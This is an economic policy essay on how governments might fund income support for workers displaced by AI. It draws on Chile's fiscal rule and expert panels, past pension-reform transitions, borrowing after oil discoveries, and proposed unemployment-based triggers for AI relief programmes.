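Governments tend to be optimistic about their own revenue. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that governments on average overestimated both growth and their budget balances. The budget error was larger in booms and rose from about 0.2 percent of GDP for forecasts one year ahead to 1.5 percent for forecasts three years ahead. Euro-area countries, whose deficits had to stay under a common limit, were even more optimistic. A finance ministry can keep its forecast deficit under such a limit by forecasting more growth. Chile was an exception in Frankel's data, and he credited the panels.

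Later evidence is less favorable. Using data up to 2019, Fuentes and colleagues find that Chile's estimates of trend growth were fairly accurate until 2006 and too high after that. Over 2003 to 2019, the estimates were too high by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. In every year from 2001 to 2019, the official calculation put the coming year's output below its trend, by an average of 2.15 percent. Later estimates put the average gap at 0.05 percent.

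The error was costly because taxes from outside mining bring in about 16 percent of GDP. If a government thinks the economy is 2.1 percent further below trend than it is, it can overspend by at least a third of a percent of GDP each year while appearing to keep to its target.

Taking the forecast away from the minister therefore removes one source of error but not the others. Trend growth in Chile had been slowing since the late 1990s, and experts who worked largely from past data repeatedly failed to recognize the slowdown. The experts on the copper panel also relied on recent prices. They set the reference price too low during the boom, so Chile saved more than it needed to, and they set it too high afterwards.

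### Three missed targets

Chile's recent record is poor. Universidad San Sebastián's *Claves del Informe de Finanzas Públicas de segundo trimestre* (2026) compares the targets with the results.

| Year | Target for the structural deficit, percent of GDP | Result, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 1.1, later loosened to 1.6 | 3.7 |

The panels were probably not the main cause. They estimate the copper price and trend output, but the ministry forecasts tax revenue, and its forecasts were far too high. The 2025 budget assumed revenue of 24.5 percent of GDP, and the government collected 21.4 percent. Spending stayed close to plan. Tax revenue from outside mining was at its lowest share of GDP since 2014, excluding the pandemic, while taxes from the ten big private miners rose 47 percent. The government had also expected a law against tax evasion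 to bring in 1.46 percent of GDP a year once fully working, an estimate it has since cut to 0.5 percent.

An AI budget could fail at the same step if a government let independent experts judge how much AI will raise output but made its own forecast of the tax on that output.

In October 2025 a new decree loosened that year's target. The council objected that over-optimistic revenue forecasts were not necessarily a good enough reason to replace a target. That month the council (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2025) told the Senate that the budget office did not expect to meet even the looser target. By then the office was projecting a deficit of 2.2 percent, but that projection was still far too low.

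In its June 2026 report, as Universidad San Sebastián summarises it, the council says the state's underlying finances have been worsening for two decades because governments passed laws that committed them to spending based on optimistic tax forecasts. It wants permanent corrections, not one-off savings. Its president, Paula Benavides, counted structural deficits in 16 of the past 18 years and described the situation as prolonged fiscal stress, according to Radio Universidad de Chile (2026).

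President José Antonio Kast's government took office in March 2026 planning to balance the structural budget by 2030, but dropped that goal in June. Chile's Ministry of Finance now aims for a deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026, 1.8 percent in 2027 and 1.5 percent in 2030, with gross debt below 45 percent of GDP. It says meeting these targets depends heavily on faster growth. But the official growth forecast for 2026 has fallen from 2.1 percent in the spring to 1.8 percent in July and 0.7 percent in October. In July the budget office also projected that spending already committed would exceed the limit in every year from 2027 to 2030.

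### The new method of July 2026

Part of the recorded deficit came from how Chile accounted for Codelco's income. The old method multiplied the gap between the market price and the reference price by the amount of copper Codelco sold, and removed the result from revenue as temporary. But Codelco has debts and new mines to pay for, so it passes on much less than that to the treasury. Suppose Codelco sells 3 billion pounds a year and the price rises 10 cents above the reference price. The old method would remove $300 million from revenue. If Codelco passed on only $100 million of its extra income, structural revenue would fall by $200 million even though the treasury had received $100 million more.

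This distortion grew as the copper price rose. In 2025 the structural deficit was about 0.75 percent of GDP larger than the actual deficit, and Dipres attributed 90 percent of the difference to the copper adjustments. In January, ESE Business School (2026) noted that higher copper prices could bring in an extra 1.4 percent of GDP in 2026 but do little for the structural balance. In April the council warned that the method could make the structural balance too sensitive to technical assumptions, according to Diario Financiero's *CFA entrega recomendaciones para perfeccionar regla que rige el gasto* (2026).

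The July decree replaced this calculation with the formula used in the table above, which scales the money that Codelco actually paid. The new method draws on the council's recommendations and is almost certainly the better measure, but it also made the new government's deficit target much easier to meet. Under the old method, the budget office had projected a structural deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for 2026. Universidad San Sebastián calculates that the change of method alone reduced this to 2.8 percent, close to the 2.6 percent target before any further savings. By October the forecast was 2.3 percent, according to Alonso (2026), in *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta*. As a useful safeguard, the decree requires Dipres to keep a record of each year's result as measured at the time, which later changes of method cannot rewrite.

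The jump in the reference price is more worrying. According to Plusmining (2025), a consultancy with a member on the 2025 panel, that panel forecast prices for 2026 to 2035. The 2026 panel covered 2027 to 2036. Nine of the ten years were the same, yet the average rose by 23 percent. Inflation explains a little of the rise, and a change of members may explain some, since 15 people joined the two panels in July, according to Diario Financiero's *Los nuevos 15 nombres que se suman a los comités* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the experts again gave a lot of weight to recent prices, just after copper had reached a record.

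One panel member calculated that copper has averaged about $3.70 a pound since 1960 and $3.50 since 1935, in 2027 dollars. If the price returned to $3.70 while the reference price stayed at $5.37, Chile would overstate its lasting revenue by about $3.4 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP. The experts have reasons to expect a price above the historical average, such as ageing mines and demand from electric vehicles, but 16 of the 24 already expect copper to be cheaper in 2036 than in 2027. *Informe de Tendencias del Mercado del Cobre* (2026), from the state copper commission Cochilco, forecasts $5.10 for 2027, which is below the reference price. If that forecast is right, the government could spend slightly more copper revenue than it collects. So far it has been cautious, and El Mostrador's *Más cobre, pero poco gasto* (2026) reports that it planned to hold spending growth in 2027 to between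 0 and 1 percent.

Chile's estimate already treats some income from the AI boom as lasting, because several members expect data centres and the power grids that serve them to raise demand for copper. The member who calculated the historical averages warned that disappointing returns on AI investment would reduce both share prices and copper demand, and forecast only $4.60 partly for that reason.

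### What a panel for AI revenue would estimate

The copper panel forecasts one price, and the treasury knows which revenue that price affects, because the revenue comes from Codelco and ten named companies. Revenue from AI would be spread across the taxes of every firm that uses AI, and lost tax on wages would offset some of the gain. A panel would therefore have to estimate AI's lasting net effect on all tax revenue.

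Revenue depends heavily on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose a country's GDP is 100, workers receive 60 and pay 30 percent in tax, and owners receive 40 and pay 15 percent. The government collects 24. If AI raises GDP to 105 and the capital share rises from 40 to 46 percent, revenue rises by about 0.26. If the share rises to 48 percent instead, revenue falls by 0.06. A panel that forecast growth exactly but underestimated the capital share by two percentage points could therefore predict a rise in revenue when revenue would fall.

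Chile's trend GDP panel would not catch this. If AI raised output while cutting wages, GDP would look healthy, and the formula could even class part of the remaining tax revenue as temporary. If AI instead left so many people idle that output fell below trend, the formula would treat the lost revenue as temporary and let the government keep spending, which would help people when they needed it. But if the revenue never came back, the experts might take years to lower their trend estimate, as they did in Chile after 2006, and debt would grow in the meantime.

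Copper also has a long price history, which helps experts judge what is normal. A pound of refined copper in 1935 was much the same product as a pound today, and the price has been through many booms and slumps since. Traders also buy and sell copper for delivery years ahead, so members can check their forecasts against futures prices. AI revenue has not yet been through a full cycle, the product changes every few months, and no futures market exists for a treasury's receipts from it. Forecasts of AI's economic effects also have a short record, so a panel could not easily tell which of its members to trust. Even with copper, a ten-year forecast made in 2026 cannot be fully checked until 2037, and a member who served the normal six years would have left by then.

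A panel would still prevent the minister from setting the estimate, and it would publish how far the experts disagree. With AI the disagreement could be very large, and an average would hide it. A cautious government could instead use the figure that three quarters of the members' estimates exceed. For copper in 2026, that figure would have been about $4.95 instead of $5.37, lowering the spending limit by roughly $850 million a year. For AI revenue, the same method might well give zero for some years, and the government would then have to pay for early income support in another way.

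Chile's treatment of lithium, another mineral it exports, may suit AI better. Under the decree, Dipres estimates lasting lithium revenue without a panel. It averages lithium revenue over the previous seven years, as a share of GDP, and counts revenue as lasting only up to that average. The government saves anything above it. If revenue falls below the average, Dipres counts only what came in, so the government never spends lithium money it has not received.

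In the earlier example, AI brings the treasury 5 a year from year 11. The lithium rule would allow no spending in year 11, 0.7 in year 12 and the full 5 from year 18, when the bird-in-hand rule would allow about 1. By then the government would also have saved 20. If the revenue stopped, the limit would drop to zero at once, but the savings could replace four years of payments. The lithium rule needs no forecast, but like the bird-in-hand rule, it pays nothing in the first ten years. It also needs a type of revenue that the treasury can identify, such as a tax on AI companies or dividends from shares in them.

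Any government that copied Chile would have to change how the rule treats spending. Chile adjusts its revenue for the business cycle but not its spending, because unemployment benefits are a small part of its budget. In the United States, paying a million displaced office workers $19,500 each would cost $19.5 billion, and under Chile's rule all of it would count against the limit. A government could exclude benefits caused by unusually high unemployment, as Norway does, but it would also need an escape clause, written in advance, with a date for returning to the target. Chile had no such clause when it sent cash to families in 2009, and it has seldom met its target since.

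## Borrowing to pay people caught in the change: the financing of pension transitions

Chile paid for its 2009 cash transfers out of savings. A government without savings could borrow the money and repay it once revenue from AI arrived. The argument for borrowing is fairness between generations, since an office worker who loses a job in 2028 is harmed by a change that may mostly benefit people still at school. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any one time, while GDP is 5 percent larger after ten years, and 16 percent larger after thirty, than it would otherwise be.

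Paying each of those 3 million people the $19,500 that a displaced office worker gets from unemployment insurance would cost about $59 billion a year, a little under 0.2 percent of GDP. If the government borrowed to make these payments for ten years and the interest rate matched the growth rate, the debt would still be less than 2 percent of GDP thirty years from now. The gain in that year alone would be 16 percent.

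*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) gives a reason the government would have to do the borrowing. Workers could protect themselves by owning shares in the companies that will replace them, but some of those companies do not exist yet. A government can tax them once they do. In the model, it taxes the owners of AI after output has jumped, when the economy may be so rich that the damage taxes usually do hardly matters. Workers who lose their jobs before the jump would need an advance on that tax money.

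A government could also immediately tax the people who gain, but that may be hard early in the transition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a period in which output rises while some workers' wages fall, and finds that the rise in output can be smaller than those workers' losses. Suppose AI raises some people's incomes by 5 and cuts other people's by 3. Output rises by only 2, and making up the losses in full would take 3 of the winners' 5. In the model, leaving everyone better off requires a profit tax combined with a tax on the workers who build AI, in proportions that change as AI improves. Few legislatures could adjust taxes that precisely, and borrowing would give them time.

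### Arguments for paying ahead of the gain

People in the AI debate have argued for parts of this view more often than for all of it. In April 2026, Elon Musk called for the federal government to send cheques to people who lose work to AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He said this would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the government increased the supply of money. His proposal would pay people before the gains from AI arrive, but the government would create the money instead of borrowing it.

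Timing matters here too. If the new money raises the money supply by 5 percent in a year when output grows by 2 percent, and people spend at their usual rate, prices rise by about 3 percent. People with cash savings or fixed wages then pay for the support. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long argued for a basic income, calls Musk's prediction possible but naive in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

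The economist Arnold Kling made a broader claim about twenty years ago, when he predicted that the debt Americans were then worrying about would look like a molehill by 2040. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the American think tank FAI, Kling's test was whether output per person in 2025 would be more than five times its level when he made the prediction. It had not even doubled. Kling may turn out to be right about AI and wrong only about the timing, but a borrower has to pay interest while waiting for the growth to arrive. The post adds that AI's value may reach people largely as cheap or free services, which generate little tax revenue.

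In a column in The Japan Times (2025), Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked whether rich countries could safely run larger deficits, in effect borrowing against ultra-rich future generations. He replied that no one should "bet the farm on it". The version in the Oman Observer also predicts that most of the resistance to AI will come from hundreds of millions of displaced white-collar workers. That resistance could delay the economic gains from AI, which gives lenders a reason to worry. It is also an argument for early support, since people with a secure income have less reason to block the change.

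The United States already needs much of the fiscal gain from AI to reduce its existing debt, and revenue used for that cannot also repay new borrowing. Fortune (2026) reports on a Yale Budget Lab study in which moderate use of AI raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent a year, enough to slow and eventually reverse the rise in the debt ratio. Generous spending on displaced workers could prevent that. Harris and colleagues also list the strain on income-support programmes among the forces that could cancel part of AI's benefit to the budget.

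### How a pension switch turns a promise into debt

Governments have borrowed before to support people during a reform meant to benefit later generations. Since the 1980s, a number of countries have moved public pensions into individual accounts. Most public pension systems are pay-as-you-go, meaning this year's workers pay for this year's pensions. The state saves little or nothing for those workers and only promises that later workers will pay for their pensions. Economists call this promise implicit debt because the state has issued no bonds for it and debt limits usually ignore it.

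If the government lets workers put their pension contributions into their own accounts, that money immediately stops funding current pensions, which still have to be paid. The state has to cover this transition cost with taxes, spending cuts, asset sales or borrowing. If it borrows, bonds gradually replace its pension promises. It owes roughly what it owed before, but the debt now appears in the official figures.

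#### A two-generation example

In the 1990s, supporters of individual accounts in the United States pointed out that Social Security, the public pension system, offered young workers a much lower return than financial markets did. In *Would a Privatized Social Security System Really Pay a Higher Rate of Return*, Geanakoplos, Mitchell and Zeldes showed why switching to individual accounts would not give everyone the higher return.

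Suppose each generation works for thirty years and then spends thirty years in retirement, and neither the number of workers nor their pay grows. Under pay-as-you-go, each generation pays 100 while it works and receives 100 when it retires, so its return is zero. Government bonds paid an average of 2.3 percent a year above inflation from 1926 to 1996. At that rate, today's young could put 100 into bonds and have about 200 after thirty years, when they retire.

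But the government still owes the old 100. If it borrows that sum, it owes 200 after thirty years. It can borrow 100 again, which keeps its debt as large as the old promise was, but it has to raise the other 100 in taxes. The government can choose who pays the cost, but it can't eliminate it.

| How the government pays for the old pensions | Today's young | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| No switch to accounts | Pay 100, receive 100 | Pay 100, receive 100 |
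| Borrows, and taxes each generation in retirement for the interest | Pay 100, receive 200, pay 100 in tax | The same |
| Borrows, and taxes later workers for the interest | Pay 100, receive 200 | Pay 200, receive 200 |
| Taxes today's young and borrows nothing | Pay 200, receive 200 | Pay 100, receive 200 |
| Borrows, and never raises taxes | Pay 100, receive 200 | Debt doubles every generation |

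In a growing economy the debt can grow too, so taxes need to cover only part of the interest:

yearly tax = (r − g) × debt

Geanakoplos and colleagues put the unfunded promises of American Social Security at about $9 trillion in 1997, the real interest rate r at 2.3 percent and the growth rate g at 1.2 percent. The yearly tax is then about $100 billion, a quarter of what workers and employers paid in Social Security taxes that year. A higher interest rate does not help, because it raises the cost of the government's debt by as much as it raises the return on the accounts. Shares have a higher expected return than bonds, but mainly as compensation for risk. Geanakoplos and colleagues conclude that only people who could not otherwise invest in shares would benefit, probably well under half of households.

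A switch to individual accounts does little to raise growth (g in the formula), while AI might raise it a lot and so reduce the tax. This is the best reason to treat borrowing against AI more favourably than borrowing for a pension switch, though it fails if interest rates rise along with growth.

Social Security is also a precedent for paying one generation at the expense of richer ones. The first Americans to retire on it had paid in for only a few years. Geanakoplos and colleagues calculate that people born up to 1937 would receive nearly $10 trillion more than they paid, in 1997 dollars, and that later generations have to make up the difference. Many of those early pensioners had lost work or savings in the Depression, and the workers who paid for them were better off. Supporters of borrowing for AI want something similar, but Social Security only needed a steady supply of wages to tax,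 which AI could reduce.

### Chile from 1981

By 1980 Chile's old pension system had about 2.5 contributors for each pensioner, down from 12 in 1955, and was running a deficit of 2.7 percent of GDP. From 1981 the military government let workers put 10 percent of their wages into private accounts, and soon made this compulsory for employees starting their first job.

The government prepared for the cost by building up a budget surplus, which reached 5.5 percent of GDP by 1980. About half of it came from a value-added tax introduced in 1975, and the rest came from spending cuts and sales of state assets.

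Workers who switched had already paid into the old system, so the government gave them recognition bonds. At retirement, or earlier in case of death or disability, the state would pay a fixed sum into the worker's account, plus interest of 4 percent a year above inflation. Officials calculated the sum by multiplying 80 percent of the worker's average yearly pay before mid-1979 by years of contributions divided by 35. They then multiplied the result by 10.35 for men or 11.36 for women, to allow for the length of retirement. A man who had earned 10,000 a year and contributed for 20 years got a bond of about 47,300, before a small adjustment for age. If he retired 20 years later, the state paid about 104,000 into his account.

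The table shows the yearly cost as a percentage of GDP. The later figures are projections that economists made in the 1990s.

| Year | Deficit of the old system | Recognition bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 1984 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 1988 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 1995 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 2005 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 2015 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The total reached 4.8 percent of GDP within two years and stayed near that level until the late 1980s. Over the 35 years it adds up to roughly 117 percent of one year's GDP, assuming steady change between the years with figures. The surplus of 5.5 percent would have covered even the most expensive year. But in 1982 a deep recession shrank Chile's economy by more than a tenth, and the surplus disappeared just as the pension bill was rising. Without the earlier tightening, the government would have had to borrow far more or cut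 pensions during the recession.

The Chilean state still had to spend on pensions after the reform, because many people had contributed little or worked informally and their accounts paid them small pensions. In 2008 the state began to top these up, and it now pays a flat pension to most older people. The IMF puts the cost at about 2.2 percent of GDP, more than the 1.2 percent that the transition itself was expected to cost by 2015.

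Chile is still borrowing between generations under a 2025 reform that raises contributions by 7 percent of wages. Employers pay the increase, which started at 1 point in August 2025 and is due to reach the full 7 in 2033. It rises in yearly steps, which gives them time to adjust. Part of the increase, equal to 1.5 percent of wages, is a loan from today's workers to today's pensioners, and workers get it back with interest when they retire.

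### Poland and Hungary

Hungary in 1998 and Poland in 1999 moved part of workers' pension contributions into private funds. Neither had built up a surplus like Chile's, and both borrowed to replace much of the revenue their public pension systems lost. In Poland, 7.3 percentage points of the 19.5 percent pension contribution went to the funds, and replacing that money cost the state about 1.5 percent of GDP a year by 2010.

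This borrowing ran into debt limits. Poland's constitution bans public debt above 60 percent of GDP, and Polish law required budget cuts before debt reached that level. European Union rules also limited both countries' deficits to 3 percent of GDP. The Union let governments exclude some of the cost of pension reform from their deficits, but only for a few years, and the transition would take decades. In 2010, after the financial crisis had pushed up deficits, Poland, Hungary and seven other members asked for more lenient treatment, with limited success.

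Hungary reversed its reform within months. The government told the roughly 3 million members of the private funds that they would stop earning a state pension if they stayed, and about 97 percent of them left. Their savings, worth around 10 percent of GDP, went to the state, which used them to pay down debt and cover current spending. Poland cut contributions to its private funds in 2011. In 2014 it took over about half of their assets, mostly its own government bonds, and cancelled the bonds, which reduced recorded public debt by about 9 percent of GDP.

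The two states' gains were mostly changes in accounting. Suppose a Polish worker's fund held a government bond worth 10,000 zloty. In 2014 the state cancelled the bond and promised the worker a larger pension instead. The government still owed the money, but the pension promise did not count toward the debt limit. This reverses the switch in the two-generation example.

The same accounting would apply to income support for people displaced by AI. The money a government borrows counts as debt at once, but the future tax revenue from AI does not count as an asset. A debt limit could therefore stop the payments mid-transition, even if that revenue was on its way. The United States has no limit tied to GDP, only a dollar ceiling that Congress regularly raises. But Dynan and colleagues point out that state governments, which run unemployment insurance, work under rules that prevent them from borrowing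 heavily for long, so the federal government would have to do most of the borrowing.

### Borrowing after oil discoveries

Pension reformers knew roughly how much they owed. A government waiting for revenue from AI is more like a country that borrows after finding oil, because the income has not yet arrived and may be smaller than expected.

Arezki, Ramey and Sheng (2016), in *News Shocks in Open Economies*, studied giant oil and gas discoveries (fields of at least 500 million barrels) in up to 180 countries. Production starts on average four to six years after a discovery. Countries roughly follow the permanent-income rule, saving less and borrowing more from abroad for about five years, then doing the opposite once the oil flows. After a median discovery, worth 9 percent of GDP, the current account worsens by about 0.2 percent of GDP in the early years and later improves by as much as 0.4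 percent. GDP rises only after five years, and the share of people in work falls slightly for more than a decade.

On average, borrowing ahead of oil has worked reasonably well. Norway's foreign deficit was close to 15 percent of GDP in 1977, and the country has since built up the fund described earlier. But Norway borrowed largely to build the platforms that produced the oil. Borrowing for income support helps people through a bad period, and may help them find better jobs, but it does little to make the gains from AI arrive sooner.

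The averages also include countries where it went wrong. Cust and Mihalyi (2017), in *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, compared growth after giant discoveries with IMF forecasts. Over the next five years, growth averaged 0.83 percentage points a year below forecast, and 1.77 points below after the largest discoveries. The shortfall was 1.35 points in countries with weak political institutions, and there was none in countries with strong ones.

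A shortfall of 0.83 points a year leaves an economy about 4 percent smaller than forecast after five years, so debt forecast at 60 percent of GDP would be about 62.5 percent. The effect is modest, and part of the shortfall may come from optimistic forecasts, because the IMF adds about half a point a year to expected growth after a discovery. The greater danger is that governments borrow more because of the forecast. In an interview with the IMF (2018), Cust called this an "expectations curse", in which citizens expect to be rich and governments spend and borrow to satisfy them.

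Cust and Mihalyi find that investors rate a country's credit more highly when its growth forecasts rise, so borrowing can be cheapest when growth expectations are highest. If most forecasters expected an AI boom, a government might likewise get little warning from the bond market that it was borrowing too much.

#### Ghana and Tanzania

Ghana found oil offshore in 2007 and again in 2010. The government wrote rules requiring it to save part of the revenue, and by 2017 it had put aside $484 million, as Cust and Mihalyi report in *The Presource Curse* (2017). But it had also borrowed $4.5 billion abroad, more than nine times as much.

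The IMF had forecast growth above 7 percent for Ghana, but after the oil price fell in 2014, growth stayed below 4 percent for three years. Ghana turned to the IMF for support in 2015. That October it had to pay 10.75 percent a year to borrow $1 billion in dollars, far more than its oil savings could safely earn. Some of those savings would have done more good paying off debt. Ghana got into financial trouble again after the pandemic, and in December 2022 it stopped paying most of its foreign creditors.

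The expected gain was also smaller than it sounded. The economist Paul Collier calculated that a field of 500 million barrels, produced over twenty years, might bring the government only about $30 a year per Ghanaian. Treating the stock-market value of AI companies as public revenue would be an equivalent mistake.

Tanzania found large gas fields in 2010. It kept its debt low, passed a law to limit its deficits, and grew at 7 percent a year instead of 6. By 2017 companies had not made the large investments needed to produce the gas, but the delay cost Tanzania little because it had not spent the expected revenue in advance. Cust and Mihalyi cite a finding that 73 percent of oil and gas projects run behind schedule, and Kazakhstan's Kashagan field took 13 years to start producing.

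The United States and most of Europe have the kind of institutions under which Cust and Mihalyi found no disappointment, but those institutions do not make the gain more certain. Poland had to abandon most of its plan even though it knew how much it owed and to whom.

### Borrowing for people who can be identified

Chile could borrow with some confidence in 1981 because officials had records of who had paid in and for how long. They could calculate each worker's bond and forecast the yearly cost decades ahead, since the number of people in the old system could only shrink. A government facing AI does not know which occupations will lose jobs, how many people will need help or for how long, or how much revenue it will have to repay the debt.

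The government can identify people once they have lost their jobs, however, and borrowing for one group at a time limits its commitment. If 500,000 office workers are laid off in a year and each receives $19,500, the government adds $9.75 billion to its debt and owes those workers nothing more when the payments end. It can then decide on the next group with another year of evidence about AI revenue. Announcing a permanent payment to everyone and borrowing for it would be closer to what Ghana did.

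American unemployment insurance already contains a small version of this arrangement. When a state's unemployment fund runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits. If it still owes money after about two years, the federal tax on its employers rises automatically each year until the loan is repaid. The law fixes the source of repayment before anyone borrows, and no one has to forecast a boom. The tax is a poor fit for AI because employers pay it per worker, so a firm that replaces its staff with software pays less. A tax on profits would put more of the repayment on the firms that gain.

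A government could also share the risk with lenders by selling bonds that pay more when the economy grows quickly. The cautious government in the earlier example borrowed 1.4 percent of GDP a year for ten years and ended up owing 16 percent of GDP. With ordinary bonds, it would pay 0.48 percent of GDP a year in interest whether or not the gain came. If the bonds instead paid 0.96 percent of GDP when the gain came and nothing otherwise, lenders who thought both outcomes equally likely would expect the same interest on average, and the government would owe no interest if it had no new revenue.

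Lenders would charge extra for this risk, and they would need to trust the government's figures. Argentina issued securities linked to its GDP in 2005 and later changed how it calculated GDP. Investors argued that the change had cost them a payment, and in 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay them about €1.3 billion. Bonds linked to AI revenue would be even harder to enforce, because no statistics office yet measures that revenue.

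## Passing the law now and paying when a threshold is crossed

A government that borrows for one group of displaced workers at a time needs a new decision for each group, and legislators may be slow or divided. They could instead decide once, before anyone knows how AI will affect jobs, by writing a trigger into law. A trigger is a measured threshold, such as a specific unemployment rate, at which a payment or programme starts or stops.

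People who favour triggers start from the same uncertainty as people who favour waiting. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the American debate about Chinese imports came only after the damage was entrenched. With a trigger, the government still has to wait for data, but legislators have already agreed on the response. If AI displaces few people, the law costs very little. A trigger determines when the government pays, but not whether the money comes from taxes, a fund or borrowing.

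### Plans that grow with the damage

The small early programmes that Dynan and colleagues favour might be a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance or modest public purchases of company shares. Alternatively, Congress could pass a law under which worker assistance begins if unemployment stays above a set level, and share purchases begin if capital's share of income stays above one. Dynan and colleagues propose no figures and warn that triggers may not work as intended.

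The AI company Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals into three tiers, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate. It chose that measure because the public understands it and the government measures it regularly. At about 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic would expand investment accounts for individuals, offer wage insurance and pay for training. At about 10 percent, it would automatically lengthen unemployment benefits in every state and pay for the basic needs of people whose benefits have run out. It would also support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided they bind every firm. The top tier begins when unemployment passes its historical peaks, and includes possible new taxes and a basic income. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, so that tier is far above November's 4.0 percent.

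An earlier set of ideas, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), also matched policies to mild, moderate and severe scenarios. One policy, from Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, was an adjustment programme that would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with displacement. The starting budget could pay $19,500 each to about 36,000 people, so the programme would depend heavily on the formula for increasing that budget.

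AI Frontiers divides its roadmap by time. Wage insurance and better benefit systems come in the near term, taxes on consumption or AI use in the medium term, and public ownership of capital in the long term. It gives no measurement for deciding when one stage has ended, and it expects the stages to overlap. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's summary of its April 2026 paper, lists cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption passed "defined thresholds", but does not specify those thresholds.

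Politicians have been more specific. Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would require federal agencies to put jobs first in their decisions if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The New York politician Alex Bores proposed an "AI Dividend", a direct payment that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the plan quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the dividend's triggers as a sustained fall in labour force participation, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or rapid productivity growth without matching job growth. Attributing any of these changes to AI would raise the same problem as attributing a layoff to it.

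Representative Greg Casar's bill would raise taxes on large AI companies when unemployment crosses a threshold. The companies would be taxed on the tokens they sell (the small units of text that a model processes) or on their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would be higher above that (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure and care (Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

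The starting rates would not pay for many jobs. If the companies sold $200 billion of AI services a year, a 3 percent rate would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Employing the 3 million people displaced in Dynan and colleagues' scenario would cost $180 billion, or 90 percent of those sales.

### What the AI companies stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology that these plans respond to, and Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, reads OpenAI's paper as advertising by a company under pressure from its planned share sale. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its own ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

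Anthropic has acknowledged that taxes on tokens or computing power would reduce its revenue and profits, but says they deserve serious study. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers to help pay for the policies it proposes and commits $350 million to research and fellowships. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI models. But neither company told Osmonbekov whether it supported the taxes now before Congress.

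The companies' interest matters most in the choice of threshold. Anthropic's framework discusses new taxes on AI only in its top tier, and unemployment might never reach that tier even if AI companies became enormously profitable. In its lowest tier, the framework proposes letting investment accounts that can now hold only index funds hold stakes in AI companies. That could give ordinary people a share of the gains, and it would bring new buyers for Anthropic's shares. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a good reason for someone other than the AI companies to set the thresholds.

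### Extended unemployment benefits since 1970

The United States already has a trigger for income support. Under the Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, people in states with high unemployment can claim 13 or 20 weeks of benefits beyond the usual 26. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber explain in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the programme seldom switches on, because its thresholds are strict and states can opt out of the looser ones. National unemployment did not pass 6.5 percent, one of the thresholds, until October 2008, ten months after the Great Recession began.

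For a state to qualify for extended benefits under the 6.5 percent test, its unemployment rate must also be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of one of the two previous years. In 2012 extended benefits ended in one state after another while national unemployment was still above 8 percent, because state rates had stopped rising. A state that lost jobs slowly to AI would fail the same test. If its unemployment rate rose by 0.1 points a year and reached 7 percent, it would be only 3 percent higher than two years before.

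Congress has temporarily extended unemployment benefits in every recession of the past 40 years, adding between 6 and 53 weeks. These emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the maximum number of extra weeks fell from 67 to zero. In MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber says this uncertainty hurts the people who depend on the benefits.

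### Claudia Sahm's half-point rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster trigger in 2019. The government would send payments to individuals when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that this condition was met by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It was met shortly before two of them began, and in November 1976 it was met without a recession.

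In July 2024 the measure reached 0.53 points. Reason reported that Sahm thought a recession had not begun and that her rule was overstating the weakness, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. The Congressional Research Service attributed about a third of the year's rise in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the labour force. No recession followed, but if Sahm's 2019 proposal had been law, the government would have sent out about $200 billion, since the proposal set the first year's payments at 0.7 percent of GDP.

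A payment that grew with the signal would have made the mistake cheaper. Employ America, a research group, objects to treating readings just above half a point very differently from those just below it. It cites Michaillat and Saez, who use their own indicator to estimate a probability of recession that rises between readings of 0.3 and 0.8 points. If payments had followed that scale, 46 percent of the money, a little over $90 billion, would have gone out at a reading of 0.53.

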